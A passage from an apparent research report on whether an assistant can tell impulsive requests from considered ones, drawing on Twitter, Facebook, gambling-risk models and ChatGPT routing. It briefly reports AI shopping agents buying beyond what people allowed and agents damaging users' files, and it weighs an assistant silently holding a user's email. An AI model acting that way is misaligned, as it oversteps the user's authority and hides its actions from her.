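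People's tweets from the weeks just before the test predicted their choices no better than all their tweets did. Thorstad and Wolff suggest that temporal horizon may be a fairly stable trait, though they had few recent tweets. If so, knowing a person's temporal horizon doesn't help much in judging the resignation, because a generally impatient person can spend months deciding to leave a job.

A user who keeps mentioning next week might be planning carefully or dreading it, and counting references to the future isn't enough to tell which. *Language about the future on social media as a novel marker* found that Reddit users who had posted on anxiety or depression forums referred to the future more often than others did, but to a nearer future. The differences in language were small. In a follow-up experiment, anxious people felt that future events were further away and were less willing to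 wait for rewards.

Other account records, such as Facebook likes, are weak evidence too. *$1 Today or $2 Tomorrow?* (Ding, Bickel and Pan, 2017) compared the Facebook likes of 6,330 people with their answers to a questionnaire about immediate and delayed money. It used the same measure of impatience, *k*, as the laboratory study of $25 today. Liking the rapper Lil Wayne's page had the strongest link to impatience, with a correlation of 0.077, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in impatience between people. Liking the webcomic *xkcd* had the strongest link to patience, with a correlation of −0.052. Age, income and culture all influence what people like on Facebook, and could explain correlations this small.

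Combining many traces helps somewhat. Models that use all of a person's likes, or the text of their posts, reach an *AUC* of about 0.64, which means that given one impatient person and one patient person, they identify the impatient one about 64% of the time. These models use dozens or hundreds of likes and posts per person, and they still predict only a general tendency to prefer money now.

### What people write and ask at night

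The largest study of how wording changes over the day is *Diurnal variations of psychometric indicators in Twitter content*, by Dzogang, Lightman and Cristianini (2018). They used 800 million tweets, collected hourly over four years from the 54 largest cities in the United Kingdom. They measured how the use of words in each of 73 LIWC categories rose and fell over an average day. Two patterns explained 85% of the variation among the 73 daily curves.

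Dzogang and colleagues call the first pattern, which accounts for 65%, categorical thinking. It combines analytic wording with talk of work, money, power and achievement. It starts to peak at 5 or 6 a.m., is strongest between 6 and 10 a.m., and is weakest when negative emotion is most common. The second pattern, which they call existential thinking, accounts for about 21%. It starts to peak at 3 or 4 a.m., when words about death and religion are common and positive emotion is low.

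The 85% figure describes the shapes of 73 average curves, not how predictable any one person's language is. The researchers also rescaled each word's use within each day, so a word that becomes slightly more common at night can count as much as one that triples. They found nearly the same two patterns without rescaling, but neither version shows how much a typical person's writing changes between noon and 3 a.m.

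The morning peak in analytic scores may reflect the kind of text people post then and have little to do with careful thinking. The researchers read a sample of tweets from those hours and found that people tended to share news, updates and links. Headlines contain many nouns and few pronouns, so they get high analytic scores.

Other word categories in the same data suggest more deliberation at night. Words that express doubt, draw distinctions, or contrast how things are with how they should be are more common in the evening and at night than in the morning. Drawing distinctions is close to what raters of integrative complexity look for, so by this measure the tweets are more differentiated at night, even though they are less analytic by another. Tweets from the early part of the night, such as 1:40 a.m., also contain more negative emotion and informal language.

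In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts. Software labelled each conversation with one of 30 topics, and no researcher read the text. On computers, "Work and Career" was the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the rankings through the night until dawn. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour.

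Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe this as an "introspective night", in which people turn from getting things done to reflecting. But the study reports only the order of the topics, which isn't enough to show such a shift. Suppose that in one city 40 people ask about travel and 30 about philosophy at 2 p.m., but at 3 a.m. only 5 ask about travel and 10 about philosophy. Philosophy has overtaken travel, even though only a third as many people are asking about it. It could rise in rank simply because questions about other topics fall further while most people sleep.

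A topic is also a poor guide to someone's state of mind. A question about the meaning of life at 3 a.m. could come from someone thinking calmly, someone in despair, or a student with an essay due. Topic rankings can also change from month to month. "Religion and Philosophy" was among the ten most common topics on phones in June but not in July.

### Judgment after midnight

Sleep researchers have more direct reasons to worry about decisions made at night. *The Mind After Midnight*, a 2022 review by Tubbs and colleagues, proposes that people who are awake when their bodies expect sleep have weaker control over their behaviour. According to the hypothesis, this happens because they pay more attention to negative things, their mood worsens, rewards affect them differently, and the front of the brain restrains impulses less effectively.

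The review draws on day–night differences in suicide, violent crime and substance use. *Circadian rhythms of mental health*, an editorial that summarises it, also describes a study in which professional footballers with interrupted sleep were slower to recall information. These findings give some support to the common advice to sleep on a decision. However, slow recall is not the same as poor judgment, and violence and suicide are far more extreme than emailing a manager. Someone who is less inhibited at night may also be carrying out a plan they made during the day.

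The effect of the hour is also hard to separate from the effects of whatever is keeping people awake. According to the review, insomnia, nightmares, alcohol, stress and anxiety can all keep people up, and can also affect behaviour themselves. Someone who has been lying awake since midnight worrying about her job may be more likely to act rashly, but the same worry might have made her just as likely to do so at noon.

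If a user mentions that she has been drinking or hasn't slept for two nights, an assistant probably learns more from that than from the hour. Drinking and lack of sleep matter at any time of day, and the hour is only an indirect sign of them.

### From the average night to one user

Even if late-night requests are impulsive more often, the hour might have no effect on any individual. The earlier worked example with Bayes' rule assumed that 30% of impulsive requests and 20% of considered ones arrive late. If 5% of all requests are impulsive, then 7.3% of night requests are impulsive, compared with 4.4% of day requests. The table shows three ways this difference could arise among steady users, who rarely make impulsive requests, and hasty users, who make them more often. All the figures are invented.

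| | Steady users' requests that are impulsive | Hasty users' requests that are impulsive | Share of requests from hasty users | Overall share impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in all three cases | 2% | 14% | 20% | 4.4% |
| Night, if everyone becomes more impulsive | 3.3% | 23.3% | 20% | 7.3% |
| Night, if only the mix of users changes | 2% | 14% | 44% | 7.3% |
| Night, if everyone becomes more careful but the mix changes a lot | 1.5% | 10.5% | 64% | 7.3% |

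The overall rate rises from 4.4% to 7.3% in every case. If the second night row holds, an assistant that already knows what kind of user it has should ignore the hour. If the last row holds, it should trust each user slightly more at night than by day. The last row is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend in the whole group runs opposite to the trend in every part of it.

Neither large record can show which case is closest to the truth. Dzogang and colleagues anonymized the tweets as they collected them, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether individuals change overnight or different people are tweeting. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also used conversations with identifying details removed, and they compared conversations from different hours without tracking individual users.

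The mix of people who are awake changes with the hour. *Associations Between Sleep-Related Characteristics and Mind Wandering in Adults with ADHD*, published in August 2026, found that adults with ADHD slept later than a comparison group but for about the same total time. A larger share of them will therefore be awake at 1:40 a.m. on an ordinary night, without necessarily being short of sleep. An assistant that treated late messages as suspect would question them more often than other people, simply because their day starts and ends later. OpenAI relies on the same link between hour and type of user when it treats active hours as one clue to a user's age.

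Thorstad and Wolff's results also show that a pattern can be much clearer in groups. Before testing individuals, they compared US states using 8.6 million tweets. States where people wrote about a more distant future had less risky behaviour, such as binge drinking and drunk driving, and more spending on things like education. The correlation was −0.47, more than twice as strong as the 0.204 they found for individuals' choices about money, though the different outcomes mean the figures aren't strictly comparable. But averaging over a whole state removes most of the differences between residents, and an assistant would need to know about those differences.

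An assistant may have the wrong hour. If its clock uses the server's time zone, or if it has only the user's country to go by, it could be off by several hours. Even the correct local time may not match the user's body clock. Someone who has just flown from London to New York might write at 10 p.m. local time, when her body clock is at 3 a.m. For a user who works nights and sleeps until mid-afternoon, 1:40 a.m. is the middle of the waking day.

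Like swearing and pace, the hour would probably be more useful if the assistant compared it with the user's own habits. If she often writes at 1:40, the time of this message is hardly evidence, but if she hasn't written after 10 p.m. in the past year, something unusual is probably keeping her up. It could be her manager's message, but it could also be a new baby or a resignation letter she promised herself she would send by the end of the month.

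## Field trials that ask people to reconsider

A system can ask people to reconsider a message and record what they do, rather than infer from the message whether they have thought it through. In the largest such trial, Twitter users withdrew or softened about one in six of the replies that a classifier had flagged as offensive. This figure doesn't directly measure how many of the flagged replies were written on impulse, because people can withdraw a reply they had thought through, or post an impulsive one despite the prompt. It may still indicate that most of the flags went to people who meant what they wrote.

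### What a change of course can show

Suppose an assistant asks every user it has flagged to reconsider. Let *q* be the precision of its flags, *s* the share of impulsive requests that the prompt stops, and *u* the share of considered requests that it stops. Then:

share who change course = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

A trial without follow-up reveals only the left-hand side. The table shows how many different levels of precision fit a result of 17%.

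| Impulsive requests the prompt stops | Considered requests the prompt stops | Precision that would give 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 57% |
| 17% | 17% | any value |

A prompt to reconsider can stop people from making requests they have already thought through. Some take it as a sign that the company disapproves, and others find it so annoying that they give up. But someone in a rage may click through without reading it.

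Withholding the prompt from a random group of flagged people shows what they do when left alone. Some would take the request back an hour later anyway, and recording who did so would give researchers an estimate of precision that the prompt had not influenced. To find out whether the flags add anything, researchers would also need to prompt some unflagged people at random. If those people changed course as often as the flagged people who saw the prompt, the flags would be useless for choosing whom to prompt.

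### Twitter's prompt before offensive replies

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised trial aimed at people who post in a "hot state". When a user tried to post a reply in English to someone else, an algorithm estimated how likely the reply was to contain harmful content such as threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. If the score passed a threshold, a prompt displayed the reply and let the user send, edit or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day. The trial enrolled 219,052 users when they wrote their first flagged reply, and randomly assigned half of them to a group that never saw the prompt.

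The classifier was good at finding offensive replies. Before the trial, five annotators judged each of 1,929 flagged replies, and most of the five called the reply toxic in 95% of cases. But users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, deleted 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, only 37 had become milder. Three were worse and 60 were as offensive as before, often because the user had changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks in a swear word. Altogether, users deleted or softened about 17% of the prompted replies.

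The gap between 95% and 17% would make sense if many people are rude on purpose. The classifier judged how the words would strike a reader, and a writer can intend that effect. Similarly, an assistant could correctly recognise the anger in a resignation email but wrongly assume that the writer didn't mean to sound angry.

The prompt changed behaviour. Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than those in the unprompted group, while their total number of replies did not change significantly. They were also 4.3% less likely to write a second flagged reply during the trial, and 12.9% less likely to write a fifth. This later effect looks more like persuasion than interrupting people in a moment of strong emotion, since they were holding back before any new prompt appeared. They may simply have learned what Twitter disapproved of.

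Users also responded less with repetition, deleting 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. The more likely explanation is that people got used to the prompt. Precision alone could explain the decline only if the classifier got worse each time it flagged the same person.

Katsaros and colleagues also expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets after posting, because they would post fewer that they regretted. Deletions averaged 18.02 per user with the prompt and 17.96 without it. The test was too insensitive for this result to settle whether the flags identified tweets that users would regret. The prompted group sent only 0.40 fewer offensive replies per user, and the standard error of the difference in deletions was 0.41. Even if people would otherwise have deleted all of those replies, the drop would have been hard to tell from chance. A better test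 would count how many flagged replies the unprompted users later deleted.

### A countdown and a tone notice on Facebook

In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues ran a much smaller trial that came closer to affect inference. In the summer of 2012, 21 Facebook users installed a browser plug-in that recorded their posts for about 11 days and then added one of three features for about 12 more. Seven people got a timer that delayed each post for ten seconds, during which they could cancel it, edit it or click "Post now". Eight got the same timer with a notice about the post's emotional tone. The other six saw pictures of people who could read the post.

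The tone notice used a list of 2,477 English words and phrases, each rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The plug-in added up the ratings and displayed a message such as "Other people may perceive your post as Negative." It had no information about the writer or the conversation.

Users generally liked the timer. One called it "at times annoying and at times handy", and others used it to fix typos or drop posts they decided weren't worth making. Users mostly disliked the tone warnings, which ignored context and made them feel judged. One man responded to a warning by posting a complaint about it with more swearing. People who received the warnings valued the chance to stop and think, but Wang and colleagues attribute that mainly to the delay.

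People may revise a post even when the warning about it was wrong. One participant typed "damn the Steelers rock", praising a football team, and was warned that her post was negative. She changed "damn" to "dang" because she didn't want people to think of her as negative. If the detector were judged by the number of revised posts, this would count as a success, although it had misread enthusiasm as negativity and there was no sign that she had written on impulse.

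The study is too small to estimate precision. Its tone notices appeared 82 times, but only 25 were negative, and half of the eight participants never saw a negative one. The study also had no unprompted group over the same period, and a technical fault made some posts disappear, so Wang and colleagues make no causal claims.

Their larger trial, published in 2014, left out the tone notice and gave 28 people the timer and the audience pictures over six weeks. In *Usable Privacy*, a university lecture summarising the results, Kafalı (2017) reports that participants clicked "Post now" on 64% of status updates and 25% of comments, and cancelled under 1% of all posts. Fourteen participants viewed the features positively, ten viewed them negatively, and four were indifferent.

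Twitter users deleted 9% of flagged replies, compared with that 1%. Flagging may find more doubtful posts than chance would, but the two prompts differed too much for these figures to show it. Twitter's prompt implied that something was wrong with the reply, while the countdown appeared on every post, including posts about films.

Some researchers still support tone feedback. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) proposes a dashboard that tells people how emotional a comment sounds before they post it, and cites earlier work in which users who could see emotional statistics about their posts wrote a higher share of neutral posts. Neutral wording is a poor goal for an assistant because it doesn't necessarily show that the user has thought any more, as with the polished resignation message.

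### Mail Goggles and the hour

In October 2008, the Gmail engineer John Perlow introduced Mail Goggles, an experimental Google feature that made people solve a few simple sums after they clicked send. Perlow (2008), in *Gmail Labs*, explained that the sums were meant to check that the sender was "in the right state of mind". The sums appeared based only on the time. By default the feature was active only late at night on weekends, and users could change the hours.

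Google does not appear to have published any results for Mail Goggles. The only public hint is that Google (2012) retired it along with other "less popular" experiments. Low use is weak evidence about whether it worked for the people who turned it on. Because those people chose to use it, even a high rate of abandoned emails would not show how well the time of day identifies impulsive messages among users in general.

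Failing to solve sums may indicate drunkenness or exhaustion, but a sober person in a fury could solve them easily. On the default settings, Mail Goggles would also have let the 1:40 resignation through on a Tuesday. Its most useful feature for an assistant was that people turned it on in advance, because someone who knows that she sends emails on Friday nights and later regrets them has better evidence about herself than a stranger can get from the time.

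### Pauses and confirmations in AI tools

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned an assistant's users to a pause before an irreversible request and then checked whether they still wanted what they had requested. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the problem.

The best evidence for asking everyone to reconsider comes from *When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026). Participants played Connect Four on a blockchain, where nobody can undo a recorded move. In some games they had to confirm each move in a pop-up window, and in others their moves went through automatically. Among 39 people who played both versions in a balanced order, the win rate was 21.2% with confirmation and 9.5% without. If each person played two games of each kind, the difference is only about nine wins, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

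This experiment had a ground truth that ordinary requests lack, because a game engine could score every move from 0 to 1. The 109 participants cancelled 66 moves at the confirmation step and chose different ones. The cancelled moves scored 0.616 on average, compared with about 0.70 for moves in confirmed games generally, so people could notice some of their own weak moves without a detector. But the replacement was better in only 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15, so more than half of the changes did not improve the move.

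Players rated their frustration at 4.54 out of 7 with the confirmations and 2.57 without, and wrongly believed that they played better without them. The benefit may also depend on the task. In the kidney studies, where no answer was clearly wrong, participants used the "go back" button in under 2% of trials.

Asking too often can remove the benefit of asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval; requiring approval could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people wanted some checks during a long task, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

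In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six ways of slowing down a chatbot. One showed its answers for only 15 seconds at a time, and another made it reply only with questions. All six increased the 24 participants' workload, the time they took, and their sense that the work was their own. The same obstacle could help or hinder depending on what someone was trying to do, which suggests that no single pause will suit everyone. Participants did only short writing tasks, so the study can't show whether a pause improves a decision.

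### When the question changes the answer

Reflective questions can change how settled someone is, as well as reveal it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a form. The trial ran once with 165 students and again with a national sample of 277 people. In the national sample, those who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who used the form.

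The researchers coded all 17,930 turns of the agent's conversations to look for a reason. The form asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up with the most doubt. The agent gave praise in half of its turns, but this was not linked to any outcome.

The link with pressing is only a correlation, and people who already had doubts may have hesitated more and so received more questions. But in the resignation case, if the assistant asks the user three times whether she is sure and she finally says no, it may have created the doubt that it takes as proof of impulsiveness. Asking once and accepting the answer carries less of that risk.

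The effect of an assistant's question can also depend on what the user wants from it. In interviews for *Beyond Tools* (2025), one heavy chatbot user said she asked for feedback on a purchase she already knew was impulsive, and then didn't buy the item. Another used chatbots to help justify his impulse purchases because he expected them to agree with him. Both seem to have known they were acting on impulse, which suggests that asking users directly will sometimes work better than analysing their tone.

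### Deciding when an agent should ask

Research on shopping agents offers a way to decide when an agent should ask before acting, without estimating anyone's mood. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 15 people descriptions of shoppers and possible purchases. The participants played the shopper and chose the most an agent should do alone: not buy, ask first or buy automatically. The cases varied in how well the product information answered the shopper's concern, whether the item was returnable, how the price compared with the shopper's limit, and whether time was short. Most answers across the 270 cases were "ask first".

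The 16 AI models in the study often went further than people would have allowed, sometimes buying after noting that the evidence was missing. People disagreed about what to allow, but each person's answers were consistent enough for a simple program to learn their limits. After learning from 30 to 40 of a person's answers, it predicted the rest with a median accuracy of 0.79. What it learned about buying clothes did not carry over to booking hotels, so an assistant probably couldn't learn from someone's shopping how freely it may send emails for them.

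The purchases were imaginary, and two of the 15 participants had co-written the paper. Still, the preference for being asked fits a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite. In it, 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

### Three policies for the resignation email

An assistant that receives the 1:40 request could follow one of three policies. It could infer whether the request is impulsive and, if so, hold the email without telling the user. It could make the same inference but ask her a question when it has doubts. Or it could ask every user to confirm a resignation, whatever their tone.

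The next table compares these policies using the illustrative harms from the earlier cost table, where one question stops four in five impulsive resignations. It treats silently holding an email the same as refusing to send it, and assumes that 20 of every 100 resignation requests are impulsive. The "good detector" catches 80% of the impulsive requests and the "anger detector" catches only 30%. Both wrongly flag 10% of the other requests.

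| Policy | Needs an inference about the user? | Total harm with the good detector | Total harm with the anger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every email | No | 200 | 200 |
| Infer and hold silently | Yes | 120 | 220 |
| Infer and ask | Yes | 80 | 160 |
| Ask everyone | No | 120 | 120 |

With the good detector, inferring and asking does the least harm, but nobody has shown that such a detector exists. With the anger detector, asking everyone is best, because the detector misses 14 of the 20 impulsive requests. With this detector, holding emails silently is worse than sending them all.

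The ranking also depends on the base rate and on how much a question bothers people. If only 5% of resignation requests were impulsive, asking everyone would do about twice as much harm as sending every email (105 against 50), and nearly all of that harm would be irritation. But these figures are based on treating a needless question as a tenth as bad as a mistaken resignation, which seems far too high when most people resign only a few times in their lives. If a needless question were only a hundredth as bad, the harm from asking everyone would fall to about 20, compared with 19 for inferring and asking with the good detector and 39 with the anger detector. So for rare, irreversible steps, even a good detector may add almost nothing to a routine confirmation.

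The table leaves out another problem with silent holding. The user may stay home the next morning, believing she has resigned. She can't correct a misreading she doesn't know about, so the assistant gets no reply that could show it was wrong.

None of the three policies strictly requires reading the user's emotions. An assistant that makes inferences about the user could rely on account history or what she says about her plans, and one that asks everyone only has to recognise that a resignation is hard to take back. Of the prompts people used in these trials, only Facebook's tone notice depended on reading emotion, and the people who got it mostly valued the delay that came with it.

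Asking everyone is worthwhile only if the question stops enough impulsive resignations. If it stopped only one in seven, at a 5% base rate, even a barely annoying question would do slightly more harm than sending every email without asking. The wording probably matters. A user can easily answer "Are you sure?" with a quick yes. If she is instead asked "Your employer may not let you withdraw this. Should I send it now or at 9 a.m.?", she learns what is at stake and has an easy way to wait. A user with a signed contract can choose "now" and lose only a few seconds. No trial seems to have compared the two wordings.

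## Systems in use at gambling operators and in chat assistants

Online gambling companies use account records to estimate whether customers have lost control of their gambling, and regulators in several countries require them to. Their models have far more data on each person than an assistant has about one request, and researchers have compared the results with customers' own answers. But in the three studies compared below, only 22% to 54% of the people flagged as problem gamblers actually were. Account history was a strong signal, and the time of day added almost nothing to it. OpenAI runs two systems that estimate ChatGPT users' distress and age, but its descriptions of them don't include error rates.

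Problem gambling is a pattern of harm over months, and someone who has it may plan a particular bet with care. A gambling model is used to identify people with this pattern, whereas an assistant has to judge whether a single message is impulsive. The comparison is still useful because it suggests how well account history can work when there is plenty of it.

### What gambling companies look for

The gambling industry calls its signals *markers of harm*. Five large operators, including William Hill and Paddy Power, met to agree on a common approach, and an industry body called the Senet Group then drew up a list of nine markers. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes how the list works. The markers include gambling more often, depositing more often, failed deposits and late-night play. Each marker adds 0 to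 3 points, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 leads to one of three levels of intervention.

Some markers compare a customer with her own past, for example when yesterday's deposit was 2.5 times her six-month average. Others use a fixed limit, such as 20 deposits in 28 days. Much of the evidence on wording and timing favours comparing people with their own habits, but a system that does only that will miss some people whose usual behaviour is already harmful. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that the Dutch regulator criticised companies for looking mostly for changes in behaviour, because a player who has always lost huge amounts seems normal. Similarly, if the user at 1:40 a.m. often sends furious emails at night and regrets them, another one would look ordinary for her.

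*Chasing losses*, or continuing to gamble to win back lost money, is harder to measure because it depends on a motive. Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, used two indirect measures: three deposits in less than 12 hours, and a deposit less than an hour after a bet. Either could mean that someone had emptied the account and was depositing more to recover the money, or that someone deposits small sums to limit spending. Neither measure was very important in their model.

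*Insights into the temporal dynamics of identifying problem gambling* (Andersson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite at a Swedish online casino, where loss chasing was one of the most consistent predictors over 4.5 years of records. The French data contained no online casino games, which France bans, so both results may be right for the kinds of gambling they cover.

Auer and Griffiths tested other substitutes with 945 casino players. On average, problem gamblers finished 78% of their sessions with less than €5 in the account, compared with 65% for other players. A single session that ends this way therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 for problem gambling.

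Problem gamblers had bet an average of €3,253 in the previous 30 days, less than half of the other players' €7,032. Auer and Griffiths think this is because many of the problem gamblers had been taking breaks. In that month, 46% of them had blocked themselves from playing for a time, compared with 12% of the others. The total amount bet can therefore make people who are struggling to control their gambling look safer than people who have no trouble with it.

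### Self-exclusion as ground truth

To train a model, researchers need to know which customers have a gambling problem. As a sign of this, many have used *voluntary self-exclusion*, in which people block themselves from a gambling site for a period they choose, from a day to a lifetime. Companies record it automatically, and it resembles the next-day test for impulsive requests because the person acts against their own earlier behaviour.

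Self-exclusion is still a poor label for problem gambling. PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), a study for the charity GambleAware, asked customers of four British-facing operators about both. Of the self-reported problem gamblers, 80% had never excluded themselves, and only 31% of the customers who had excluded themselves were problem gamblers.

People block themselves from gambling for many reasons. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) describes a study of 7,732 self-excluders, which found that half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had held their account for less than a week. Nearly a fifth had gambled for less than 24 hours. Some of them may have excluded themselves on impulse.

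Self-exclusion is hard to predict, too. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, 2022) used the records of 25,720 gamblers in six countries to predict who would exclude themselves in January 2021. Only 414 (1.6%) did. They trained models on five countries and tested them on the sixth. The AUC of the best model for each country (the chance of ranking a future self-excluder above a gambler who did not self-exclude) ranged from 0.67 in Spain to 0.79 in Austria.

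If the Austrian scores followed bell curves of equal width for players who later excluded themselves and those who did not, a cut-off with equal error rates in both groups would catch about 71% of future self-excluders and wrongly flag 29% of everyone else. Because only 1.9% of Austrian players excluded themselves, fewer than one flag in 20 would be right.

Past self-exclusion was the strongest single predictor. Among the 204 people who had excluded themselves in the previous 30 days, 13% did so again, compared with 1.5% of the rest. But very few people had recently excluded themselves, so a rule based on this alone would have missed 388 of the 414 people who went on to do so.

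### How often the flags are right

A questionnaire is a better ground truth. The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) has nine questions, such as whether gambling has caused the person money problems. Answers run from "never" (0) to "almost always" (3), and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Three studies have compared account records with PGSI scores and reported both how many of the problem gamblers a model identified and how many of the people it flagged were problem gamblers.

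| Study | Customers | Share who were problem gamblers | Problem gamblers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC (2017) | About 10,000, United Kingdom | 14.6% | 73% | 54% |
| Perrot and colleagues (2022) | 1,472, France | 7.5% | 75% | 22% |
| Auer and Griffiths (2026) | 963, North America | 17.4% | 52% | 23% |

PwC used up to a year of betting records from the four operators. Perrot and colleagues obtained records of poker, sports and horse-race betting from the French regulator, which combined each person's accounts across all licensed companies. The table gives their results for the people they held back for testing. Auer and Griffiths used only the 30 days before each person answered, and tested their models on a fifth of the 963 people.

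The base rate explains part of the gap between the first two rows. If PwC's model had kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate among the French gamblers, its precision would have dropped from 54% to about 35%. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the games, the records or the people who answered. Only 1.1% of the gamblers whom the French regulator emailed completed its survey, so those who did may not be typical.

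One of Auer and Griffiths's five models is a real example of the accuracy problem described earlier. It classified 83% of people correctly, the joint best result, by classifying almost everyone as not having a gambling problem, and it found only 3% of the problem gamblers. None of the five models gave reliable probabilities.

Some false alarms are closer to correct than others. Of the 383 people the French model flagged, 83 were problem gamblers, 208 had milder signs of trouble on the questionnaire, and 92 had none. Talking to someone with milder signs might be quite reasonable. An assistant's false alarms could include similar cases, such as a user who has thought through whether to resign but not her notice period.

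Missing records also cause errors. About 75% of PwC's problem gamblers used more than one gambling site, so each company saw only part of their gambling. Perrot and colleagues tried to allow for such gaps by removing some people, such as those who gambled mostly offline. The share of problem gamblers they identified then rose from 75% to 85%, but they removed only people whom the model had misclassified, so the figure could only go up. An assistant has the same gap in its records, since a user may also discuss her job with her partner, a friend and a different chatbot.

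In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked Canadian online gamblers how well a system should perform before anyone used it. Their answers implied a minimum sensitivity of about 74% and a minimum specificity of about 69%. The French model meets both minimums. At the French base rate, however, only 16% of the flags from a system that just met them would be correct. It is unclear whether the same gamblers would accept such a system if they were told that about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

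### What history and the hour each add

Adding betting behaviour to PwC's model raised its AUC from 0.751 to 0.905. The earlier version used only facts about the customer, such as age, sex, job and how long the account had been open. When each version flagged the riskiest fifth of customers, the share of problem gamblers caught rose from 45% to 73% with betting behaviour included, and precision rose from 33% to 54%.

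A few months of records are enough to get most of this benefit. PwC found a large gain from one week of betting data and little further gain after three to six months. Heirene (2026) compared 30 days with six months of records for 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites, and the two performed similarly, according to a University of Sydney summary. Andersson and colleagues also saw no significant decline in performance when they cut up to 90 days from the data.

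Problem gamblers in PwC's data bet more at night, and the share of a person's sports bets placed between midnight and 4 a.m. was one of the model's 18 markers. Not every operator had recorded this marker, so PwC also ran the model without it and without failed deposits, which also had incomplete data. The AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.903.

Overlap between signals probably explains this. People who bet at 3 a.m. often also deposit repeatedly and bet in large volumes, and the model already used that information. The hour could be more informative to an assistant with no history of the user, because there would be less overlap. It would still be a weak signal, and it would become less useful as the assistant learned more about the user.

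Gambling several nights in a row may be more informative than gambling on one night. AlphaGalileo's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* describes a model that the University of Amsterdam developed with the Spanish regulator. The model looks for patterns that include playing at night for days on end, which is harder to explain by a single late shift or one evening with a crying baby.

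PwC also looked for warning signs within a single day, which comes closest to judging one request. It grouped about 434,000 days of betting by how much people bet and how they had done on their previous betting day, then picked out 39 patterns distinctive of problem gamblers. In one, someone who placed more than 800 bets in a day places at least 50% more on the next.

Of the 39 patterns, 20 followed a win and 19 followed a loss. If winning puts people in a good mood, a system that detected only anger or misery would miss about half of these warning signs. It would also miss the cheerful user who wants to quit her job and travel.

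PwC chose the daily patterns because they fitted problem gamblers in its own data, and did not test them on new customers. The patterns identified 36% of problem gamblers in the group with the most intense and erratic play, but only 11% among people who bet small sums on sport nearly every day. The ground truth was still whether the person had a gambling problem, and nobody asked customers whether they regretted that day's bets.

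### What companies have to do with a flag

According to Auer and Griffiths, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Ontario are among the places that require online operators to assess customers' risk. In many jurisdictions, a high rating leads to set restrictions, such as no more marketing, no bonuses or no access to certain games. A wrongly flagged customer loses some offers, which is a fairly minor harm.

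Dutch rules rely more on conversation. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator publishes new guidance on duty of care issues* explains that companies must hold a personal interview with a player when they suspect excessive gambling or addiction. If the signs are serious, they must advise the player to join Cruks, the national self-exclusion register. This is close to the policy of inferring and then asking, with a person doing the asking. However, few players respond.

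PwC shows how the threshold for flagging a customer should depend on the planned response. It tested several thresholds on the higher-risk customers, a third of whom were problem gamblers. With a low threshold, the model caught 81% of the problem gamblers, and 62% of its flags were correct. To set a high threshold, PwC treated a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss, which by the earlier formula means acting only when the probability is above 75%. Then 85% of flags were correct, but the model caught only 16% of the problem gamblers. PwC suggests using several thresholds at once, so that a company might message a customer at moderate risk and freeze an account only when it is nearly sure.

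Gambling companies also have a reason to set the threshold for flagging problem gamblers too high, because flagging these customers puts their largest source of income at risk. In May, SBC News (2026) reported an estimate by the French regulator that 600,000 people, nearly 9% of registered online players, were problem gamblers. They brought in €1.2 billion, or 60% of online gambling revenue. The regulator said the gap between its count and the operators' own was inconsistent with the size of their customer base.

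Regulators have therefore begun to check the flags themselves. The Netherlands Gambling Authority has access to operators' pseudonymised records and commissioned a tool to compare levels of risky behaviour across companies. Such checks require someone outside the company to hold the data, which would be far more intrusive with conversations than with bets.

### ChatGPT's routing of emotional messages

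Chat assistants have a much shorter record of acting on such inferences. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model when its system detected "signs of acute distress", whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT already had a *router*, a program that chooses between a quick model and one that reasons for longer. OpenAI's reason for the change was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

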